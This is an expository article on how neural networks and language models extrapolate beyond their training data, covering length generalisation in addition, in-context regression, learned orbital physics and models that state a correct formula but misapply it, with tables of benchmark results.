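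### Networks made of straight pieces

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input x, it computes max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other. The network adds up many of these bent lines, so its output is a chain of straight pieces. Further layers add more bends, but a network with finitely many units has finitely many bends, so its output is a straight line beyond the last one. With several inputs, the same is true along any direction away from the origin.

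Suppose we train such a network on x² between −1 and 1. With 20 units it can join the points of the curve at −1, −0.9, −0.8 and so on up to 1, which keeps it within 0.0025 of x² over the whole range. The last piece runs from 0.81 at x = 0.9 to 1 at x = 1, so its slope is 1.9. If there are no further bends, the network continues along 1.9x − 0.9:

| x | x² | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.905 |
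| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 18.1 |

More units bring the final slope closer to 2, the slope of x² at x = 1. The line approaches 2x − 1, which is below x² by (x − 1)². Even a perfect fit inside the range would therefore give 19 at x = 10. A larger network could also have bends beyond 1, but the training examples don't determine where they should go.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output of a very wide two-layer network approaches a constant slope as inputs move farther out in any direction. In their experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the slope became nearly constant almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots.

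The networks did extrapolate linear functions well, provided that the training inputs surrounded the origin in every direction. If one input was constant during training, or always had the same sign, the errors were much larger. Ordinary linear regression can work with less varied data because it can fit only linear functions. A network can represent many other functions, so it takes more examples to rule them out.

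Which functions a network can extend depends on the type of units it uses. Networks of tanh units extrapolated tanh functions when the training range was wide enough, and two-layer networks of squaring units extrapolated quadratics. Four-layer networks of squaring units failed to extrapolate quadratics, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

Xu and colleagues used the same idea to explain why some networks can find shortest paths on larger maps than those they were trained on. The shortest distance to a town is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the distance to the neighbour plus the length of the connecting road. If the network is designed to take the minimum, it only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Networks that took a sum over the neighbours instead extrapolated badly. In each of these successes, someone who knew the form of the answer built the nonlinear part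 into the network, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this requires expert knowledge or a long search.

### Learning a polynomial from a prompt

A transformer can also learn a function without any change to its weights. The prompt lists several inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input, and the model predicts the missing output. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained transformers on prompts from random linear functions and found that the models predicted about as well as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. They could not have done this by recalling functions from training, because even the closest of the 32 million functions in the training data would have been a poor match for a new one. The transformers may instead have learned a general method of regression.

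A general method should also work for larger numbers. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested this with polynomials of degrees 1 to 6 and no noise. They trained a separate transformer for each degree, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, and then drew the coefficients from wider ranges. These are the results for straight lines, where the last column is the error relative to always answering zero:

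| Range of coefficients | Mean squared error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 0.37 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 0.65 |

Least squares is exact in every row because two points determine a line. Multiplying every output in the prompt by ten also makes the least-squares prediction ten times larger, whereas the transformers' predictions grow by less.

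As the new input moves away from the training range, the predictions level off at fixed limits, whatever function the prompt contains. This happens partly because a standard transformer rescales its final internal vector to a roughly fixed size before converting it into a prediction, which limits how large the prediction can be. Every polynomial except a constant eventually exceeds that limit. A ReLU network trained on x² would at least keep rising.

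Naim and colleagues then trained a transformer without this final rescaling. Its predictions no longer had a maximum size, but its errors on the wider ranges were about as large as before. They suspect that attention is a second cause. Attention sets how much each example in the prompt contributes to the prediction. For inputs between −9 and 9, the first layer's attention was so concentrated that the model was in effect using fewer than two examples. However, spreading the attention more evenly did not restore accuracy, even when they trained the model that way from the start, so the concentration may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

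### Adding longer numbers

Addition follows the same rule for numbers of any length, so it is a popular test of length generalisation, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. Ordinary transformers do badly on this test. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), small transformers trained on mixtures that included addition all scored zero on sums of seven to ten digits. Three features of how a sum is presented make a large difference.

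Whether a transformer can add longer numbers than those it was trained on depends partly on how it keeps track of positions. To add 123 and 456, it has to pair the 3 with the 6, four symbols later. With ten-digit numbers, the matching digits are eleven symbols apart. A transformer processes all the symbols at once and usually gets their order from a code attached to each position. If it learns a separate code for each position, the codes beyond the longest training example stay untrained. The standard transformer in *Rational Transductors* (2026) used such codes, and after training on 10 to 40 digits, its accuracy dropped to 0% immediately outside that range. Index hints, which give the digits in the same column a shared label, can help. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary transformers struggle to extend binary addition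 without them.

Digit order matters because carries move from right to left. For example, 4444 + 5555 is 9999, but 4445 + 5555 is 10000, so the first digit of an answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers. If the model writes the answer backwards, each digit depends on only one column and the carry from the previous one. With both index hints and backwards answers, transformers can extend addition by 10 to 15 digits, according to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). The result also depends on the model's random starting point. In that study, models trained on sums of up to 35 digits from hundreds of different starting points varied in their accuracy at 40 digits.

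Writing out the intermediate steps helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. If it passes a carry along one column per layer, a long enough chain of carries will need more layers than it has. Written steps let it compute part of the answer, record the result and continue from there. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained models on written steps and the use of an external tool. Mamba, a model that reads its input in order and keeps a running memory, learned multiplication from examples with up to 20 digits in the first number and was still correct at 1,000 digits. Transformers trained on the same steps generally didn't extend the rule as far.

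Another approach is to lengthen the sums gradually. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) first trained a model on correct sums of 1 to 16 digits, written backwards. In each later round, the model answered sums one digit longer, and the researchers trained it on those answers. It became nearly perfect on sums of up to 100 digits without being given more correct answers, although it only had to extrapolate by about one digit at a time.

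Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) report the furthest extension beyond the training examples in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. Their small network controls a device that moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. They trained it on records of a hand-coded program doing schoolbook addition. The records showed what the program read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state. After training on 250 records of decimal sums with at most three digits, the best networks made no errors up to 5,000 digits, the longest length tested. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines took more than 50 million correct steps in a row.

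The next table compares results for addition, including those from *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026).

| System | Digits in training | Result on longer sums |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, *Recurrent Looped Transformer* | 1–8 | 59% of answer symbols correct at 9 digits, about 15–17% at 32 |
| Standard transformer, *Rational Transductors* | 10–40 | 0% of sums correct just beyond 40 digits |
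| Training on its own answers, *Self-Improving Transformers* | 1–16 at first | Nearly perfect up to 100 digits |
| Transformer with an added running state, *Rational Transductors* | 10–40 | 100% of sums correct up to 1,000 digits |
| Grid controller, Papazov and colleagues | 1–3 | No errors up to 5,000 digits |

The last two systems have a running state that can hold the carry. Each step depends only on the current symbols and that state, so a sum far longer than the fitted examples still consists of steps within the fitted range. In effect, the systems interpolate instead of extrapolating, as long as small errors in the state don't build up over millions of steps.

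Random test sums can miss serious failures. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits in that column add up to 9, which happens in one out of ten random columns, so random tests almost never include a carry that passes through 20 columns in a row. An older network, the Neural GPU, handled random binary sums 100 times longer than those in training but failed on sums with long carries. This is why Papazov and colleagues also tested numbers that repeat a single digit, such as a string of nines.

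### Which tasks should extend

Researchers have tried to predict which tasks transformers can extend beyond their training examples by asking which programs transformers can imitate. C-RASP is a small programming language for this purpose. Its programs count the symbols so far that meet certain conditions, then compare the counts. For example, a string of brackets is balanced and nested at most four deep if the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones stays between 0 and 4 throughout and is 0 at the end.

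*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under idealised training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP program. No such program exists for deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a task that has long been difficult for transformers. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that the predictions have generally matched experiments. Transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks with C-RASP programs and tend to fail to do so on tasks shown to have none.

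The theorem guarantees success once the training examples are long enough, but it doesn't give that length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for transformers with two layers. This holds even for a perfect learner that has every example up to the chosen length.

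The proof uses polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. For each equation, there is a C-RASP program that accepts only certain strings whose letter counts solve it. If the equation has no solution, this program always agrees with one that rejects every string. If it has a solution, the two programs first disagree on a string long enough to contain that many letters. A computable limit on the length needed to tell the programs apart would let us decide whether any such equation has a solution, by checking all strings up to that limit. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

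Real computers store numbers with fixed precision, and for transformers with that restriction, Yang and colleagues found a limit on how long the training examples need to be. The limit grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case the learner needs examples that long. Most useful rules may need much shorter examples, but we can't tell from the theorem which ones do.

### One algorithm or many shortcuts

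Sometimes researchers can work out what a network computes. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a small transformer that added numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. It had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually learned to answer the others too. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding two angles. It then scores each possible answer c for the sum of a and b by

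cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for several whole numbers k. Each score is 1 for the correct remainder and lower for any other. With a single k the runner-up is very close, so the network adds the scores for different k to make the right answer stand out.

The network learned a real algorithm, but its inputs are always pairs of the same 113 numbers that appeared in training, and only the pairings are new. It has no larger inputs on which to fail, so checking all 12,769 pairs would prove it correct, whereas ordinary addition has infinitely many pairs to check.

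Language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic by combining shortcuts instead of following one coherent procedure. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Nikankin and others that found such "bags of heuristics" inside a model. For example, one part of a network might make answers between 150 and 159 more likely while another makes answers ending in 8 more likely, so together they produce 158. Enough of these shortcuts can cover the sums that are common in training, but they give no reason to expect correct answers where none of them apply.

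### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues looked for the same difference in physics. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's law of gravitation and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems not in its training data.

They then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. If it had already learned Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also used PySR to find a formula for the forces the model predicted. Newton's force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. PySR found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include the distance. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they repeated the procedure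 with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, PySR found the correct law.

The test shows that the model did not reuse Newton's law for a new task, but the model may still have learned something general about orbits, because predicting them doesn't require forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model could predict a planet's next position by fitting an ellipse to its earlier positions.

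Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found signs of this. They first changed how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so at the start of training the symbols for neighbouring positions were unrelated. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves, and added noise to past positions during training so that the model would learn to recover from its own small errors.

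They then varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal values almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. With only two, the force reached 0.999 and the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Two positions suit Newton's law because it works like a recurrence of order two. If p(n) is the planet's position relative to the sun at step n, then for a short time step Δt,

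p(n+1) ≈ 2p(n) − p(n−1) − GMΔt² × p(n)/r³

where r is the planet's current distance from the sun and GM sets the strength of the sun's gravity.

The same kind of network can learn either description, depending on a simple design choice. The model that used 100 positions made more accurate predictions because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based version would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. Finding a force in a network's internal values also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

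### Predicting the next term

In *IntSeqBERT*, Nakasho (2026) trained a transformer on about 220,000 OEIS series, giving it each term's approximate size and its remainders after division by every number from 2 to 101. The model predicts the same quantities for a missing term, and a separate program searches for a whole number that matches them.

On 10,000 series that were not in the training data, the largest version got the last term exactly right 19.1% of the time. Without the remainders, the figure fell to 11.8%. An ordinary transformer got 2.6% right, but it could only output numbers below 20,000, so it could not have answered correctly on many of the series. The random split may have put one series in the training data and a closely related one in the test data, as with the Fibonacci and Lucas numbers, which would make the test easier.

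Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the answer:

| Size of the last term | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Below 100 | 68.3% |
| 100 to 100,000 | 20.8% |
| 100,000 to 10²⁰ | 0.3% |
| 10²⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | 0.1% |

In a related test on terms hidden anywhere in a series, about 96% of the model's estimates were within a factor of 3.2 of the true size. The model evidently learned how series grow much better than their rules. To find a large number, the search needs several correct remainders, and the model gets each one right only about half the time on average. If ten predictions were independent, all ten would be right about once in a thousand attempts.

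### A better rule or a later failure

Training can produce a rule that extends beyond the examples even when the examples don't require it. Papazov and colleagues constructed a controller that reproduces every binary addition of up to three digits but stops too early on longer sums. It needs only 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the correct program. Some of their networks were large enough to represent either, so the training data could not have ruled out the wrong one. Yet five of the six training runs with these larger networks passed the addition tests at 5,000 digits. In a similar experiment with binary multiplication, five of six runs passed tests at 1,000 digits. The researchers don't yet know why training tends to produce the rule that extends. Two older types of network with a running state did equally well on binary arithmetic, so the result isn't limited to one design.

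But these networks learned from records of every action a hand-written program took, as well as from questions and answers, so the people who prepared the data already knew the rule. Nobody can supply such records for an unexplained OEIS series.

Training a network of the same design on more varied examples often only moves the failure further out. When Naim and colleagues trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 instead of −1 and 1, the error for coefficients between −5 and 5 fell from 4.29 to 0.03. At twice that range, the error rose to 1.61. The wider training also raised the error on the original range from 0.000009 to 0.01. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on backwards addition did poorly on inputs longer than those in their training. Also training them on longer examples of a related task helped, but often only up to the length of those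 examples.

Training a network on many different rules, so that it becomes good at learning new ones, has a similar weakness. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used this approach in 2023 to teach a transformer invented languages in which words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) reports that the model struggles with rules only slightly different from those in its training. For example, its training included words meaning "repeat five times" but none meaning "repeat nine times". The model also applied rules of the familiar kind inconsistently.

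Passing a longer test doesn't prove that a model has learned the rule. Yang and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers, even with 3 billion parameters, while models trained on 30-digit sums could add 60-digit numbers. The models trained on 30-digit sums may have learned addition, or they may fail at 70 digits. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can choose a test length that is always enough to show that two grid controllers will agree forever.

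The researchers extracted a finite table of states and actions from each of several trained networks. GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs, which the researchers checked, that the tables carry out the intended procedure on numbers of any length. The proofs apply to the networks themselves only if the networks' internal values never drift far enough to change an action. The researchers have evidence for this from tests, but no proof.

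## Why can a model state the right formula and still misapply it?

Papazov and colleagues had to extract tables from their trained networks to see which procedure the networks had learned. A language model can write down its formula, so we can check the formula and the calculation separately.

Finding a rule, stating it and applying it are different abilities, and many tests measure only one or two of them. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) had language models label objects as "wudsy" or not according to a hidden rule, such as "blue or small, but not both". To succeed, a model has to find a rule that works and apply it, but never has to state the rule. Other tests supply the rule and measure only application, so a model can't fail them by picking the wrong rule.

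### A formula and new numbers

Barman and colleagues tested stating and applying on ten language models. They paired 214 school word problems with new problems that have the same structure but a different setting and different numbers. In one of the originals, a woman gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model receives the letters a, b, c and d for these quantities and has to write a formula for her income:

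(a − b − c)d

In a second step, the model receives its own formula and the quantities from the paired problem. In that problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each, so the right answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It applied 181 of those formulas correctly with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the researchers enlarged the new quantities so that the largest in each problem had 13 digits. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B did worse, with only 2.3% of its answers correct even though more than 85% of its formulas were still right.

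The test conditions made the calculations harder. The researchers turned off Qwen's thinking mode, in which it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and limited the length of answers. When they gave Qwen3-32B the large quantities without asking for a formula first, it scored 45.3%, about the same as the 43.5% it scored across all 214 problems when using its own formulas. Having to use a formula made little difference, so the difficulty lay in the arithmetic.

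Applying a formula can take more steps as the numbers get larger, even though the formula stays the same length. With the school method, multiplying 347 by 17 takes 6 single-digit products, while multiplying two 13-digit numbers takes 169. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes an experiment in which networks with 2 to 12 layers, trained in the standard way, got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right. According to the researchers, a model has to store earlier results while it produces later digits, and these networks had not learned to do so.

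One way a model can store intermediate results is to write them down. In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave models rules made of one to five simple operations, such as adding, doubling and squaring, to apply to numbers from 1 to 9. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.6% of the single operations right on their own. When it had to give the final answer immediately, it got only 27.5% of the problems right. When it was given the same numbered instructions and asked for each intermediate result, it got 97.2% right.

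### Do small slips explain the failures?

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake spoils the answer, it completes t steps correctly with probability

pᵗ

Barman and colleagues also ran an addition test whose results we can compare with this formula. The prompt contains a complete rule for adding two numbers column by column. At each step, the model adds the last digits and the carry, writes the new digit in front of those already written, and removes the last digit of each number. For 95 + 17, the model first writes 2, carries 1 and is left with 9 and 1. It then writes 1 in front of the 2 and carries 1, which goes in front to make 112.

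Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. A success rate of 90% over five steps implies a per-step success rate of p = 0.9^(1/5), or about 97.9%. Over 35 steps, that predicts 0.9⁷, or 48%. The gap between 48% and 39% could easily be chance, since there were only 100 sums of each length. If the true success rate at five digits were 87%, the formula would predict 38%.

Llama-3.1-70B got 82% of five-digit sums right, which predicts 25% at 35 digits, but it got none of the 100 sums of that length right. If its true success rate had been 25%, the chance of missing all 100 would be less than one in a trillion.

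Even for Qwen3-32B, the written steps rule out the simple version of the explanation. Under that version, about 98% of the steps should have been right. Across all the sums, which had up to 50 digits, the model wrote the correct carry in only 49.4% of steps and the correct new digit in 14.2%. It got 90 five-digit sums right but wrote a correct sequence of steps for only 24 of them. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a 0 at every step and its last recorded step would have returned 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

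The model evidently reached most of its answers in some other way, perhaps the way it adds when nobody supplies a rule. Small slips in that calculation could still produce the decline. When the researchers asked only for the sum, Qwen3-32B got 26% right at 35 digits. If its error rate per digit were constant, it would get 15% right at 50 digits, and it got 13%. But this match is weak evidence, because it covers only two lengths and nobody has observed the process itself.

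The supplied rule helped Qwen3-32B with long sums, although the model didn't follow it properly. At 35 digits, the model scored 39% with the rule, 26% when asked only for the sum and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way. It removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, so writing out the shrinking numbers may have helped it line up the columns. The rule rarely helped the other models.

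### Longer chains

Adding long numbers tests two things at once, because the numbers and the calculation both get longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) kept each step equally easy. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge needed and the list of words supplied the plan, so the test measured only how well the model applied them.

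Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50%. By the formula pᵗ, a model has an even chance of completing

log 0.5 / log p

steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. A gain that looks tiny on a test of single steps can therefore make a model reliable on tasks ten times as long.

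The formula assumes that p stays constant, but the models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Smaller models also got worse when the whole history was correct, so length caused some of the decline. The largest models were almost unaffected by length, but earlier errors still made them less accurate.

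Llama-3.1-70B got no 35-digit sums right. The effect of earlier errors can't explain this, because a single mistake makes the whole sum wrong. Its accuracy would have to fall even when all its earlier work was correct, as the smaller models' accuracy did here. Some of its answers may also have been unreadable or cut off, and Barman and colleagues counted such answers as wrong.

Missing answers are common in long calculations. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out, such as "add the last two results". Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. At 95 steps, 43% of the wrong responses contained no answer that the scoring program could read. This can happen when a model reaches its output limit before it answers. In one example from *ISA-Bench* (2026),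 which tests models on programs for unusual instruction sets, a model reached the limit while still reasoning about how to draw a rectangle, and the scoring program tried to run the reasoning as code.

Among the models that usually showed their steps, the most common first error was an arithmetic mistake. But errors such as skipping a step or using the wrong earlier result rose from 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest. Accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% when every value stayed below 100, so large numbers weren't the only cause of the decline.

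The 15 models average 63% at 5 steps. If we apply pᵗ to that average, it predicts less than 0.02% at 95 steps, but the actual average is 20%. This gap doesn't show that the models recover from their mistakes, because large differences between models can also produce it. Suppose one model completes 5 steps 99% of the time and another 27%, so they average 63%. At 95 steps, the formula gives 83% for the first and almost zero for the second, an average of 41%. We therefore have to test the formula on one model at a time.

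Written reasoning removes much of the problem. In the running-total test, the thinking versions of Qwen3 did equally well at turn 100 whether or not the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list whose numbers they could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the large model DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. If mistakes are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The task is somewhat easier because a model can add the numbers in any order.

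### When finding the rule is harder

In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) found that models doing short calculations had more trouble understanding rules than carrying them out, the opposite of what the earlier experiments might suggest. They changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways, for example by reversing the digits of every number before and after the calculation. Under that rule, 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and the answer is 223. Models either had to work out the change from examples or were given a description of it.

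GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% with the description and no examples, but 47.3% with 512 examples and no description. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5 72B on three of the changes, with 512 examples in both conditions.

| Change | Examples only | Examples and description |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the first number with a trigonometric value | 30.7% | 99.6% |
| Reverse the digits | 24.9% | 85.3% |
| Give the answer in another number base | 36.0% | 43.6% |

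With the first two changes, the model's main difficulty was finding the rule. With the third, it did badly even when the prompt stated the base. Converting 133 to base 8, which gives 205, means dividing repeatedly by 8 and collecting the remainders. This takes a longer calculation than negating an answer or adding a constant. Most of the expressions in this benchmark contain only one operation, which helps to explain why the models usually applied the rules well here but did badly with 35-digit sums.

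Familiar rules can also interfere with new ones. When the researchers gave + the meaning of ×, Qwen2.5 72B scored 44.5% after 512 examples. When they used a letter for the operation instead, it scored 99.6%. The model easily learned a new symbol for multiplication but had trouble overriding the usual meaning of +.

GPT-5 was an exception to the general pattern, scoring 87.7% from 512 examples alone and 83.7% from the description alone. With only one example, many of its answers marked wrong followed from another rule that fitted the example equally well. Accepting such answers raised its score by up to 59 percentage points, but made almost no difference once it had 16 examples.

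### Stating a rule and acting on it

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built a text game called Hero's Journey that measures all three abilities. The player reads accounts of earlier adventures and has to work out a hidden rule. For example, a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it, and its role determines the weapon's colour. The player then faces a new guardian and has to travel to the armoury, buy the right weapon and go to the fight. In other tasks, the hidden rule concerns an extra action, such as a ritual, and when to perform it.

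One score measures how well the player can state the rule. The other measures success in the game and is lower if the player needs several attempts. Both run from 0 to 1, and these are some of the averages:

| Player | Hidden rule | Stating | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Class determines size, role determines colour | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Class determines size, except for one role | 0.00 | 0.60 |
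| GPT-OSS-120B | Class determines the extra action, role its timing | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Humans | Class determines the extra action, role its timing | 0.57 | 0.57 |

GPT-OSS-120B could often describe at least part of the third rule but almost never acted on it efficiently. Gemini did fairly well with the second rule but couldn't describe it. This doesn't prove it had found the rule, since it had only four sizes to choose from and the accounts mentioned several of them. In some tasks, the models' success followed the odds of picking a weapon at random from the accounts.

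The researchers also let two models name the right item or list the right actions in a single reply. On tasks with extra actions, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy in these replies was 0.27 higher than its score for playing. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which is strict about wasted attempts. A player who succeeds on the second of five permitted attempts gets

(5/2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.375

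instead of 1. Humans lost points this way too. On the rule with one exception, all seven participants stated the rule perfectly but averaged 0.78 for acting on it, because people mistyped names, went to the wrong place or experimented. Qwen3.5-27B did better at playing than at answering directly on tasks with extra actions, since it could learn from failed attempts.

### Current models, with and without code

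Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, and several had to answer without written reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested larger models at different reasoning settings and counted an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right. Each pair gives accuracy with little or no reasoning, then with as much as possible.

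| Model | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6%, 98.4% | 14.2%, 97.8% | 6.6%, 91.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6%, 92.4% | 20.2%, 63.6% | 16.4%, 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2%, 91.0% | 20.6%, 42.2% | 21.8%, 48.0% |

GPT-5 must have known how to multiply in both conditions, so its failures at the low setting came from application.

Later models are still limited when they can't write out their reasoning. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models can multiply three-digit numbers this way more than 90% of the time, but even frontier models can't multiply five-digit numbers. Models do much better when they can reason first. In an informal test called *LLM Mental Math*, updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each attempted seven multiplication problems five times and got all 35 answers right.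 The hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is a popular curiosity, so the models may have seen the answer in training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newer model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover. A model can't get such scores if it regularly misapplies the rules it knows. But the scores don't show how long a calculation it could do reliably without code.

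The length of a calculation matters much less when a model can run code. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding pairs of long numbers. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes with 20-digit numbers, and accuracy fell further as the numbers grew. Errors in carrying or in lining up the digits accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code avoided the decline. It usually wrote a short Python script for the sum. The script for adding two 1,000-digit numbers is no more complicated than the one for 20-digit numbers, so the model only has to state the calculation and copy the numbers correctly.

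### Slips and wrong rules

Models tend to misapply rules when inputs fall outside the familiar range, so these errors resemble out-of-distribution failures. A transformer trained on short sums fails on longer ones, and a language model that can recite the rule for addition may fail on them too.

Correct calculation fixes a wrong answer only when the model's formula is right. At the 13-digit scale, Qwen3-32B got 121 of the 214 word problems wrong, and for 101 of those its formula was correct. A program that evaluated the model's own formulas would have fixed all 101 and raised its accuracy from 43.5% to at least 89%. It would not have helped with the other 20, where the formula itself was wrong.

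Checks can also catch slips, but only if the cause of the slip doesn't also make the check fail. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote over several attempts helped only a little, and that asking models to verify their own answers didn't fully stop earlier errors from causing new ones. An old pencil-and-paper check compares remainders after division by 9. It catches a missed carry, which makes a sum too small by 10, 100 or another power of ten, because these all leave a remainder of 1. But if a model shifts a whole number one column to the left, it multiplies that number by ten. This doesn't change the remainder, so the check misses the error.

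Some errors in applying a formula are systematic rather than random. A model may have learned a procedure for carrying digits that works for short numbers but fails for long ones, much as Kripke's quus agrees with addition only for numbers below a certain size. This could explain why Llama-3.1-70B failed completely at 35 digits. Its prompt contained the right rule, but its outputs may have followed a different one. If so, the same model might repeat the error on further attempts, while a program that runs the stated rule would still get the sum right.

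Code can't handle every kind of application. Choosing the best flight for a traveller, for example, involves judgements that are hard to program, so the model has to do some of the steps itself. For long tasks of this sort, *LEAD* (2026) concludes that splitting the work into parts is necessary for stable performance. Sinha and colleagues also found that removing earlier turns from a model's input reduced the effect of past mistakes.
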